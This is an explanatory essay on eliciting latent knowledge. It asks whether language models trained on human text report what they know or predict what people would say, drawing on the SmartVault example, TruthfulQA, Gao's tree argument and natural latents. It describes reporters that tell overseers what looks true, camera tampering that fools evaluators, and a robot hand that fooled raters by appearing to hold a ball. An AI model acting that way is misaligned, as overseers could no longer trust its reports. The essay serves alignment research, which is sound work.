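# Does Training on Human Text Make Language Models Report What They Know or Predict What People Would Say?

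## Two ways a model can learn to answer questions

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next words of a text. It learns from an enormous body of writing, most of it by people, and its developers then train it further to answer questions. Two processes could produce its answers. The model might translate the information it relies on for its own predictions into human terms, or it might predict what a person would reply and give that as its answer. For most everyday questions, both processes produce the same answer. Their answers differ when people are mistaken or cannot know the answer, which is also when an honest answer from a very capable model would be most useful.

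Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, call the underlying problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses to make its predictions but does not necessarily state. The name and most of the vocabulary come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for training models under several levels of oversight, still describes the problem in the same terms. Researchers disagree about whether human text pushes a model toward one process or the other. The disagreement is easiest to follow in an example that doesn't involve text.

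### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond from thieves. It is full of sensors, and its machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record if the system took those actions. People rate the predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The system then searches many action sequences for one whose video has a high predicted rating.

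Some of those sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal. Others let a thief swap it for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after it is gone. The search compares only the videos, which are identical, so it cannot distinguish a safe diamond from a stolen one that still appears on screen. The owner could install more cameras, and Christiano and colleagues do not object to that, but they are unwilling to rely on it because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat those cameras too.

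The predictor, however, has to represent the theft somewhere. Suppose the robber puts a false screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. A predictor that had missed the screen would get the later frames wrong. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what it means for a model to know something, but they list informal signs. The central one is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact, and the model predicts better because of it.

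To get at this information, they add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The owner can then ask, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner didn't understand how the theft worked. The aim is deliberately limited to avoiding answers that are clearly wrong given the predictor's own information. The reporter need not explain unfamiliar physics or settle borderline cases, such as whether a diamond is still the same one after someone has replaced its atoms one at a time.

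### Same answers, different machinery

The obvious way to train a reporter is with questions that people can answer confidently. A weak AI runs the vault, so that people can easily spot any theft or tampering. They watch the videos and label them, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the labels. Developers hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI is in charge and people can no longer tell what is happening.

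Christiano and colleagues test this hope on a simplified case in which the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. Observing some of the variables lets one infer the probable values of the rest. The person's network might contain one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might contain a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The two networks describe the same room but have different ontologies, the sets of concepts they use to represent the world.

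Training could produce a reporter called the direct translator, which searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond, checks whether its location counts as inside the vault, and sets the person's variable to match. It could also produce a human simulator, which takes from the predictor only the opening of the video, the actions and the predicted ending, then infers and reports what a person who had seen them would believe. The simulator's answer therefore depends on how things look, not on where the predictor places the diamond.

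The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a later contest for solutions, illustrates the difference with two worlds that produce identical video. In the first, the diamond is safe, and in the second, someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator must answer "yes" in both worlds because its inputs are the same. The direct translator answers "yes" in the first world and "no" in the second.

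Training cannot separate the two reporters because the second world never appears in the training data. A question enters the data only if a person can tell what happened, so the person's belief is true for every training question. The simulator reproduces that belief, and the translator reports what the predictor represents, which is also true in such easy scenes, so both match the label. They therefore have the same loss, which is the measure of how far a model's answers are from the labels that training tries to reduce. Adding more questions selected the same way doesn't change this, because the two reporters will agree on those too.

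Harder questions would help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider a human operator who secretly plans tampering that would fool anyone who only watched the video, then labels the outcome truthfully. A reporter that imitates such a viewer would make errors on these cases. But training might instead produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for every trick a human operator could have thought of. That reporter would pass these tests and fail only after training, when the vault's AI exploits some property of transistors that no human has in mind.

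*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a later online post, argues that the simulator goes wrong because it does its own reasoning, at roughly a human level, instead of reading off the results of the predictor's better reasoning. The post warns against interpreting the simulator as a system that aims to look good to people. A reporter with this structure would give wrong answers to hard questions even if, in some sense, it was trying its best.

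### What a labeling mistake does

Now suppose that a person watches a video, fails to notice a swap, and wrongly labels the diamond safe. The translator answers "no", and its loss goes up because its answer doesn't match the label. The simulator makes the same mistake as the person, so its loss does not increase. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano (2021) concluded that if people keep adding labels and sometimes make mistakes, training will end up with the model that predicts their answers, however strongly it favored honesty at the start.

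Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, put this on a formal footing. They define an honest answer as the model's own best guess. If someone asks about a variable Y, the answer y is honest when, for every other possible value y′,

P(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the model observes),

where P comes from the model's own picture of the world. Training, on the other hand, rewards agreement with an evaluator's best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, then every model that performs optimally under all conditions is a simulator of the evaluator. Optimal performance in that situation includes getting the same things wrong.

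Their second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In this case, training could still produce the simulator but is no longer certain to. They give the example of a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of them right. Throughout training, "Is this code correct?" and "would the engineer call this code correct?" have the same answer. The answers differ on code whose flaw is too subtle for the engineer to find.

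This second theorem depends on the assumption that training does not favor one equally capable model over another. In practice, training finds some of the functions that fit a data set much more readily than others, and researchers usually expect it to favor the simpler ones. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the model in their account has nothing to translate. When translation is needed and the labels are clean, the outcome depends on which reporter is easier to learn.

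### The price of each reporter

A reporter can read the predictor's internal state, so its added complexity is only what it needs beyond what the predictor already contains. The direct translator needs a rule for computing each human concept from the predictor's variables. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason. At first sight this favors the translator, which has to identify the concepts but doesn't need the relationships between them that a person uses to draw conclusions.

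Christiano and colleagues therefore consider charging the reporter for complexity during training:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × (sum of the squared parameters of the reporter)

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and λ sets how heavily complexity counts. When all the labels are right, the two reporters have the same loss on the answers, so training favors the one with the smaller second term. The sum of squares is a crude measure of complexity, but Christiano and colleagues think essentially any measure of this kind runs into the same counterexample.

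The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends on how complex the human picture of the world is, so it doesn't increase as the AI gets bigger, but the translator's can keep increasing. If the predictor models the world in terms of solid bodies, a rule for counting the people in a room can be fairly short. If it models molecules, the rule must also specify which arrangements of molecules make up a body, and modeling atoms or fields adds further layers. At some point the translator becomes more complex than the whole human model, and the complexity penalty that was meant to rule out the simulator selects it instead.

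An appendix to the report illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between live and dead according to three simple rules. Imaginary observers see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and they infer still and moving objects from how these counts change. The predictor tracks the individual cells. A reporter that translates must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, which takes storage proportional to the pattern's size. Simulating the observers requires only their rules for how objects behave, and these rules grow more slowly as the objects get larger. If the objects are large enough, simulation may be simpler.

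Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor reasons, so they reject the penalty after finding one plausible failure. They concede that their example with layers of physics is not very realistic, and that the layers could not go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. The counterexample shows that the simulator can incur the smaller penalty, but not how often it would.

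Penalizing computing time instead of complexity makes training more likely to produce the translator. The translator can reuse the hard inference the predictor has already done, whereas the simulator must work through a person's reasoning afresh for each question. But if that reasoning is easy on the training questions, the simulator's computing time is again fixed, while the translator's rises with the size of the predictor. The Alignment Research Center's contest drew 197 proposals, many of them for other ways to penalize the simulator, and the write-up gives a counterexample to each main family of proposals.

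Some invented numbers may make the trade-off easier to see. Suppose the learner gives a reporter with a description length of k bits, the number needed to write it down, a starting weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so that every bit saved doubles the weight. Suppose also that the translator must cover 1,000 human concepts, each taking 20 bits for every layer between the predictor's terms and the person's, and that a full model of human reasoning takes 50,000 bits. With one layer, the translator takes 20,000 bits, which makes it 30,000 bits shorter than the model of human reasoning and gives it the higher starting weight. With four layers, it takes 80,000 bits, which makes it 30,000 bits longer and gives it the lower weight.

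Labeling mistakes also count against the translator in this calculation. If it gives each mistaken label a probability of about one in a thousand, each mistake adds a penalty of 10 bits. In the one-layer case, 3,000 mistakes would then cancel its lead. If people mislabel one question in a thousand, that happens after three million questions. Because mistakes accumulate while the lead stays fixed, this is one reason to want a reporter that learns from few examples. Christiano and colleagues note that a reporter needing only 10,000 examples could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000.

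### What changes when the predictor learns from text

A language model is trained in several stages, of which pretraining is the first and by far the longest. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, which documents a family of open-source models, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. About 10 trillion of those tokens are synthetic (generated by software), so "human text" is no longer an exact description. A shorter stage with the same objective follows, on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes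 the usual steps. The model first learns from examples of instructions and good responses. A separate reward model then learns from thousands of ranked comparisons which responses people prefer, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some developers add tasks that a program can check. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines each stage of one openly documented model, OLMo 2, whose training ends with tasks of this type.

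In the vault example, the base model corresponds to the predictor, and post-training is the main stage at which a reporter could form. The people who write the examples and rank the responses play the same role as the people who labeled the videos. They can be wrong, and they can reward only what they are able to judge. Using tasks with checkable answers partly avoids the problem of human error, but only where someone knows how to write the check.

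A language model differs from the vault's predictor in how much it contains before any reporter exists. A base model has spent its whole training predicting what people write, so it already contains a model of human belief and speech, and the simulator may need little more than a pointer to that model. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano (2021) gave this as a reason for concern about any AI whose task involves predicting people. Such a system can reuse its existing machinery to give the answers a person would give, whereas honest answers may require new machinery to put its internal model into words. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano illustrated the comparison with made-up figures of 1,000 bits for the part that predicts human answers and 10,000 for the part that answers honestly. Both parts would share a trillion-bit world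 model, so its size cancels out of the comparison.

Christiano and colleagues agree that some reuse is almost inevitable if the predictor and reporter are trained together, but they left it out of their main argument because modeling people from scratch might be easier for a reporter than translating. In that case, just blocking access to the predictor's model of people would not be enough.

Pretraining also reduces the number of bits needed for translation. A model that predicts stories and police reports about stolen diamonds needs some equivalent of the concepts "diamond" and "stolen", and links between those concepts and the words for them. The reduction would be greater if human concepts are natural abstractions, summaries of the world that many different learners would arrive at. In the invented example, suppose the reporter still has to locate each of the 1,000 concepts separately,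 using 10 bits for each. Translation then takes 10,000 bits, down from 80,000 but still more than a 1,000-bit pointer. But if a single 500-bit rule connects all the concepts to their words, because the model already uses that connection whenever it reads or writes, translation takes fewer bits than the pointer.

Training on human text therefore makes it easier for a model to learn both to report what it knows and to predict what people would say. The dispute is over which becomes easier by more. Nobody has measured either effect in a real model, and changing a single assumption can make the invented figures favor either side. A third view is that a base model learns to voice many characters and post-training selects one of them, so what the model reports depends on what that character would believe and say.

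Christiano and colleagues discussed language models only briefly, to illustrate how a model's concepts might not match human ones. They wrote that people can recognize some of the structures inside a large language model, but that many others are unrecognizable. Such models might think mostly in human concepts that researchers haven't found yet. They might also do part of their thinking in ways that have no short explanation, and become harder to understand as they surpass people. In that case, Christiano and colleagues warned, it will be less and less clear whether the models use words to explain their own beliefs or simply to predict what a human would say.

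## The argument that predicting human text favors human simulation

The case for expecting a language model to become a human simulator has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including what they get wrong.
2. A model that does this well contains a model of human judgment, already connected to the words in which people state their judgments.
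3. Later training on human answers reuses the cheapest machinery that fits those answers, and the model of human judgment is the cheapest.
4. So, unless developers do something to prevent it, the trained model predicts what people would say.

Weak versions of the first two premises are hard to dispute. Text contains mistakes, and a good predictor of text has to account for them. But the conclusion also requires the model's representation of human judgment to be easier for training to reach than what the model has learned about the world, and there is much less evidence for that.

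### Learning people's mistakes

During pretraining, the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a question about a common misconception appears on 100 web pages, and that 70 of them go on to repeat the misconception while 30 give the truth. If the model gives the misconception a probability of q and the truth a probability of 1 − q, its average loss is

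−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7. Information about which answer is true can't lower this loss any further, unless it also helps the model work out which kind of page it is reading. And if a developer takes the most probable answer each time, the model will repeat the misconception every time, not just 70% of the time.

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call false answers "imitative falsehoods" when they are likely given the text a model learned from. Other errors come from poor learning. For example, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123, when the correct answer is 152,643. A larger model should make fewer errors of this second kind, but it should produce more imitative falsehoods because it matches its training text more closely.

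To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 short questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The questions include what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot and which relative you may not marry in California. For the first batch, they wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and threw out the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They used what they had learned to write the other 380, but didn't try those on the model first. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. "No comment" therefore passed, so they also scored whether each answer was informative.

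A person with internet access and about two minutes per question answered 94% of 250 sampled questions truthfully. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58% of questions. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, which the person gave 87% of the time and the model 21%.

Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, a variant of GPT-3 with different training data, was 17% less truthful than one about a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest of four GPT-3 models gave the true but uninformative answer that you smash a mirror. The largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

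The wording of the questions can't fully explain why larger models did worse, because they did better on questions with exactly the same syntax that didn't involve misconceptions. The selection of questions is a fairer objection, since removing those the largest GPT-3 got right biases the comparison against that model. But the trend also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, which wasn't used in the selection. Some of the small models' advantage came from saying less, because answers became more informative as models grew.

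These figures describe models from 2021 and earlier. Lin and colleagues added results for several newer models in an appendix, including one that OpenAI had trained on human ratings. The newer models did better but still scored well below the person. The questions and reference answers have been public since then, so a recent model might score well partly because it saw them in training.

Even a perfect score on TruthfulQA would be compatible with simulation, because a model could get one by predicting what a careful fact-checker would say. Somebody knows the right answer to every question, and each answer has a published source, such as a Wikipedia page. A low score is ambiguous because GPT-3 may have learned the right answer and not given it, or may never have learned it. Lin and colleagues noted that research on the insides of models could not yet reliably distinguish these cases. The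 results are good evidence for premise 1, that imitating text reproduces people's errors, but they don't show whether GPT-3 had learned better answers than the ones it gave.

### What counts as a tree

Premise 2 is about what a good predictor of people must contain. Leo Gao (2023), in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, gives an example in which a model predicts what a camera will record, and the scene includes a person who looks at objects and decides whether they are trees. The person follows some procedure that turns what they see into a verdict, "tree" or "not a tree". If the person does this often, an internal feature that matches the procedure's output will help the model predict the recording.

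The procedure people use to identify trees can go wrong. Someone who knows little biology may mistake a good fake for a living tree. To predict what this person does next, the model has to expect that mistake, and a feature that tracked only real trees would give the wrong prediction. Predicting people therefore requires modeling the procedure they actually use, including its mistakes.

A natural reply is that people mean more by "tree" than whatever passes their inspection. They are trying to identify real trees, and would change their answer if someone showed them the wire and plaster. Gao tries to make this precise by imagining that the person keeps improving their inspection procedure indefinitely, in ways they would endorse, such as studying a biology textbook. "Actually a tree" would then mean whatever the procedure would classify as a tree in the limit. But the process might never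 converge, or it might converge on something other than real trees. Human irrationality and limited intelligence might also make it extremely slow. Gao concludes that the concept may not be well defined. Even if it is, it is much less useful for predicting what someone who hasn't read the textbook would say about the fake today.

Gao pictures a superhuman model that uses most of its circuitry to form a best guess about what will happen, in terms that may be quite alien to people. A smaller set of circuits might work in more humanlike terms and serve only to predict people. Or the main circuitry might be so capable that the model doesn't need this smaller set. A large enough reporter could then build a human simulator of its own.

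The model may still represent the tree as a fake. If the next hour of video includes rain that turns the fake to pulp, the model needs to represent what it is made of, just as the SmartVault's predictor needed to represent the false screen. The tree argument is about whether the fact or people's verdict better predicts what people say. When people are fooled, their words match their verdict rather than the fact, so a reporter trained on those words will do better by using the verdict.

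Gao had once hoped that models trained on human writing would learn human values, so that developers would only have to direct a model to search for plans that fit its learned concept of those values. Gao gave up this hope because of the tree argument. Training most strongly favors learning how people judge outcomes, and a plan can satisfy that judgment merely by looking good. Gao compares this to a known failure of training on human ratings, in which a simulated robot hand moved between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

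One commenter objected that future models will act in new environments as well as read, while a person gives them feedback, and that a model that earns approval for cutting down a tree will have to learn how the person's words correspond to real things. Gao replied that the feedback comes from the same fallible procedure, so a model could cut down the tree and put a papier-mâché copy in its place without the person noticing. That seems right about any single judgment. Feedback over time should do somewhat better, because the person may discover the fake after it rains and correct the earlier judgment, but this only helps with fakes that somebody eventually discovers.

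Another commenter suggested that ordinary, fallible concepts might be good enough if developers only want honest help with building the next system and don't search very hard for plans that score well. Gao found this plausible. The argument is about the limiting case of really superhuman systems, and it is meant to counter the idea that having human concepts somewhere inside such a system is enough to make things go well.

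### Asking for the actual thing

Gao thinks that asking a language model whether the object is *actually* a tree, as opposed to something that people would call a tree, only defers the problem. The model learned the word "actually" from the way people use it. They call something "actually a tree" after taking a second look or asking an expert, which are better procedures but can still go wrong. The model's answer would therefore still reflect human judgment, though of a more careful kind.

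Gao mentions in passing an earlier obstacle with base models, citing Jacques Derrida's phrase that there is nothing outside the text. A demand for the real truth is itself text in the prompt, and a base model continues it like any other text. If such demands appeared mostly on conspiracy websites, the most likely continuation would be a conspiracy theory.

Gao argues that a model might be unable to comply with the developer's request even if it correctly identifies what the developer is asking for. An analogy is a person in a room with a computer that predicts what a camera will see by simulating every molecule in the scene. If someone asks whether there is a tree in the scene, the person understands the question, but that doesn't help them work out the answer from the positions of an enormous number of molecules. The part of a model that handles language could similarly be unable to interpret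 the part that predicts. If no training question required translating between the two, training would not have built the machinery to do it.

In one sense, "the actual thing" may be simple to specify. Gao credits Collin Burns with an excellent argument that a fairly small number of bits would be enough to single out the truth inside a model. But Gao doubts how much a short description helps. The shortest description of the solution to a very hard puzzle can be the puzzle itself plus an instruction to solve it. Following that instruction may take a huge amount of computation, and the solution may be very large when written as a neural network. A 500-bit rule that connects a model's concepts to human words would help the translator only if a network could also apply the rule with little computation.

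The TruthfulQA results contain a little evidence on plain requests. Lin and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 several prompts, some of which encouraged truthful answers and some of which discouraged them. The choice of prompt significantly changed how often the model was truthful, but not how often it was both truthful and informative. The gain from encouraging truthfulness must therefore have come from answers that were true but uninformative. GPT-3 was a weak model by present standards, so this is little evidence of how a better one would respond to a plain request.

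The problem is more serious the further a model's concepts are from people's, and the molecular simulation's are very far from them. Much of Gao's remaining optimism comes from the chance that "actually a tree" is useful in the model's own terms, or easy to compute from them. However, Gao expects the distance to grow as models become more capable.

Learning from text does not guarantee that a model starts out representing the world much as people do. Predicting the next token is an odd task that people are very bad at, and it requires a model to learn the exact proportions in which writers choose among phrasings that mean the same thing. In one common scheme for dividing text into tokens, the word "tree" has four unrelated tokens, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space comes before it, while the different meanings of "tree" have to share those tokens. Gao says language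 models can still be extremely good at their task, because they don't have to think like people. But these oddities count against assuming that a model that writes like a person must represent the world like one.

### The missing cookies

A more extreme version of premise 2 is that a base model contains *only* models of human judgment. Roger Dearnaley defended this version in the comments on a post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The post explains why they had lost confidence in a method for finding a model's knowledge without human labels.

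The method searches a model's internal activations for something that is consistent in the way knowledge should be, assigning probability p to a statement and 1 − p to its negation. Farquhar and colleagues object that the beliefs of anyone the model simulates could be just as consistent. They expect very capable models to represent huge numbers of other entities. One of these might be nearly identical to the model's own agent but wrong about the point in question, because it is useful to reason about what would follow if one were wrong. They think it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from that of the entities they simulate, but they tried and failed to think of a way to search for the difference.

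Dearnaley went further and argued that pretraining turns a base model into a simulator of the processes by which people produce text, so a direct translator would have no secret knowledge to report. The closest thing would be a sort of average of everyone's opinions on a subject, before the model adjusts for the biases of the person whose text it is predicting. Dearnaley guessed that the model computes this average about halfway through its layers and adjusts it afterward. The model might gain something more like its own knowledge later, when developers train it to play a consistent assistant.

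One of the post's authors asked whether a base model might also simulate entities that never appeared in its training text. Dearnaley agreed that it might, and explained that "human simulator" was shorthand that covered several authors working with editors and reviewers, a community that keeps revising a Wikipedia page, and any fictional character a person has written. This is much broader than the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe, which reproduces what a person would believe after watching a particular video. The community behind a Wikipedia page often knows more than any one person who might rate a model's answers. So even if a base model contained only simulators in Dearnaley's sense, some of them could be right where the rater is wrong.

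Someone else replied that a base model would predict a character's future claims better if it could identify which ones were false. Dearnaley asked how a model could find out about facts that differ from general opinion when it has only its training text and its ability to reason about that text. The reply was a short story. A mother bakes cookies, and her children all say that they want to eat the cookies in the kitchen, not knowing that their father has already eaten every one. The children go into the kitchen, and the model has to write what happens next.

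All of the children believe that the cookies are there. A model that averaged their opinions would have them find the cookies, but a good model would have them find none, as GPT-4 did when it continued the story. To do this, the model has to track where the cookies are separately from where anyone thinks they are. The children's beliefs help predict what they say on the way to the kitchen. Once they open the door, the absence of the cookies matters more, and it changes what they believe.

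Dearnaley could have answered that the model is tracking the storyteller's opinion, since the storyteller knows that the cookies are gone. The commenter anticipated this reply and argued that the model would then need a separate notion of reality for each kind of story, and for each story within a story, and would have to learn each one from scratch. It is simpler to keep a single picture of the world and treat each text as a small set of departures from it. Even fantasy mostly works like this, since fire still burns unless the author has changed that rule.

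Dearnaley called this a good point and withdrew the word "averaged". If the training text contains enough evidence of something, and knowing it helps predict tokens, a large enough model could discover it even if no person had. Dearnaley still maintained that a base model uses such discoveries only to predict humanlike text, and also questioned whether the model would store truths in a recognizably different way from common beliefs. Catholic theology and vampire lore help with prediction only in some contexts, but the same is true of many facts about people.

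This concession rules out defending premise 2 by claiming that a base model has nothing to translate. The cookie story, however, only separates what the characters believe from what the author knows, while the hard cases for honesty are those in which the author is wrong too, or nobody knows the answer. A model can learn about those cases only if its training text contains traces of facts that the writers missed. Some text does. As Gao points out, much training data consists of log files and other material that no person composed, and a model can predict a machine's log better by modeling the machine than by modeling anyone's opinion of it. Similarly, a newspaper archive contains both one week's confident forecasts and the next week's results, so representing whatever made the forecasts fail may help a model predict the text.

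### Which machinery training reuses

Suppose a base model contains both a model of human judgment and a model of the world, and the two sometimes disagree. If premise 3 is right, training on human answers will draw on the model of human judgment because that is easier. Christiano and colleagues observe that a human simulator is, in a sense, the correct way to produce the labels, since human judgment produced them.

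The starting point of post-training also favors simulation. A base model predicts text, so its answer to a question is one that some author might have written. Post-training then changes the model's parameters in small steps. If the predicted answers already match most of the labels, there is little left to correct, and the corrections need not make the model compute its answers from a different part of the network. Simulation is therefore likely even if a complete description of the translator would be somewhat shorter.

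However, the people who wrote the training text are not the people who rate the answers, and this difference matters. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that raters label 10,000 answers and get 100 of them wrong. In 60 cases they share a popular misconception, and in the other 40 they slip or misread the question. On another 200 questions, they avoid a popular misconception by looking up the answer. Suppose also that the model's picture of the world is right on all of these questions, and that each label a reporter fails to match adds 10 bits to its loss.

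| Reporter | Labels it fails to match | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 60 shared misconceptions and 40 slips | 1,000 bits |
| Simulator of a typical author | 40 slips and 200 answers the raters looked up | 2,400 bits |
| Simulator of the raters | at most the 40 slips | at most 400 bits |

With these numbers, the labels favor a model of the raters most, then honest translation, then a general model of what people say. Premise 3 therefore needs a simulator that predicts how a careful person with a search engine would answer while following the developer's instructions. A base model has most of the material for this, because its training text includes fact-checking columns, corrections and reference works, and picking out that sort of author may take few extra bits. The difference between authors and raters probably makes the simulator only slightly more complex, but it has a larger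 effect on which mistakes to expect. A model that simulates careful raters won't repeat the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and it will look honest on nearly every question that people can check.

Computation is a harder problem for premise 3, since only the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning for each question. Even after finding a bug in the code that Friedl and colleagues' engineer is judging, a simulator has to estimate whether the engineer would have noticed it. On training questions where the engineer is always right, this extra work never changes the answer. A neural network has a limited number of layers to compute its next token, which is some reason to expect training to favor a model that skips this work.

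It is unclear how strong this reason is, because the model may already do some of the work of predicting people. A base model that predicts code reviews has to estimate which bugs reviewers notice, and it may have learned a quick rule for doing so, such as expecting them to miss errors that depend on the timing of two processes. The trained model might also report its own analysis of code and arithmetic, where it has usually done the analysis anyway, but predict what people would say about diet or history, where its training text consists largely of people's opinions. Premise 3 would then be true only for some subjects, and a test on one subject would be weak evidence about another.

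Human text may also add less to the case for simulation than it first appears to. In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, the predictor is so large that training favors simulation even when the reporter has to learn human reasoning from scratch. If pretraining has already taught some of that reasoning, training can favor simulation with a simpler predictor too. But this effect is limited, because pretraining can at most remove all the learning that simulation requires. The amount the reporter has to learn in order to translate can vary far more, and pretraining on human text affects that as well.

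## The argument that shared human concepts make translation cheap

How much a reporter has to learn in order to translate depends on how far the model's concepts are from people's. The optimistic argument is that they are close. Some concepts summarize the world so well that most learners will find them. Human words mostly name such concepts, and a model that learns to predict those words is even more likely to acquire them. The model's internal state should therefore already contain most of what people ask about, in roughly the form they ask it, and a short mapping should be enough to put it into words. If so, the counterexample in which the translator grows with the predictor may never arise in practice.

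John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the claim about the world into three parts. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same concepts. As an example of the first part, a gear contains a huge number of atoms, but you need only its angle of rotation to predict its effect on the rest of the gearbox. Similarly, when balls bounce around in a box, chaos soon makes their starting positions useless for prediction, while their number and total energy stay useful.

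A model can predict well without having such concepts in an accessible form. In a molecule-by-molecule simulation like the one in Gao's analogy, nothing marks which molecules belong to a tree. Yet many neural networks trained only to predict have a single neuron, or one direction in the activity of a few neurons, that responds to trees. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) attributes this to the networks' limited capacity. Noise drowns out a tree's molecular details before they can affect a distant observer, so a network that can't carry much information from place to place predicts best if it keeps a summary of the tree and drops those details.

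A call for research proposals, *Evaluate the extent to which large language models have natural abstractions*, connects this hypothesis to ELK. If it is true of large language models, it limits how hard translation can be and rules out the worst case. The call asks for experiments on whether training favors human simulators in practice and for studies of how models' concepts change with model size.

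### Two conditions on a natural latent

A latent variable is a quantity that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give an exact definition of a natural one. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observed parts of the world, usually separated in space or time. A latent variable Λ is natural over them if it satisfies two conditions:

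P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)  (mediation)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), for some functions f₁ and f₂  (redundancy)

Mediation means that the two parts are independent once you know Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means that you can work out Λ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly satisfies both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in any sizable region, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about how molecules move in one region by observing a distant one.

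Now suppose you flip a biased coin 1,000 times, with a 70% chance of heads on each flip. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. Each half will contain about 350 heads, give or take 10, so you can estimate the bias to within about 0.02 from either half alone. The two estimates will be nearly the same, which is the redundancy condition. The mediation condition also holds, because once you know the bias, you can learn nothing more about the second half from the first. If you didn't know the bias, 352 heads in the first half would be strong evidence that the second half will be mostly heads too.

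The size of the halves matters because a single flip gives very little information about the bias. Precision matters too, because no finite number of flips reveals the bias exactly. But if the two people round their estimates to the nearest tenth, each will get 0.7 almost 99% of the time. The halves are not quite independent given the rounded figure, because a coin with a bias of "about 0.7" might have a bias of 0.74, and 370 heads in the first half would suggest that it does. Most useful natural latents are approximate in this way.

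Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. For redundancy, the error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part, written H(Λ | X₁). In their coin example, every bias is equally likely beforehand. Someone flips the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. Seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a complete guess. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half.

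The majority side can be recovered from either batch, but it isn't a natural latent because it doesn't make the two batches independent. Knowing the coin's exact bias does make them independent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if two parts are independent given one variable, and a second variable can be recovered from either part alone, then the first variable determines the second, because it accounts for everything the parts share. The theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately, and here it implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

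### When translation is guaranteed

The translation result concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who may use completely different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both learners assign the same probabilities to the observations and divide them into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and that these parts are independent given either learner's latent. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob could use if and only if hers is a natural latent.

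One direction follows from the theorem about the coin. Because Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is recoverable from each part, Bob's determines Alice's. For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, it has no remaining variation to correlate with X₂. To guarantee that Bob's latent determines Alice's even in this case, Alice's must be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so Alice's must be a function of X₂ too, which is the redundancy condition.

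Suppose Alice owns the SmartVault and Bob is its predictor. If they make the same predictions about some parts of the scene, "the diamond is on the pedestal" is a natural latent over those parts, and Bob's latents explain how the parts are related, then whether the diamond is on the pedestal is a function of Bob's latents. This holds even if Bob has no separate variable for the diamond.

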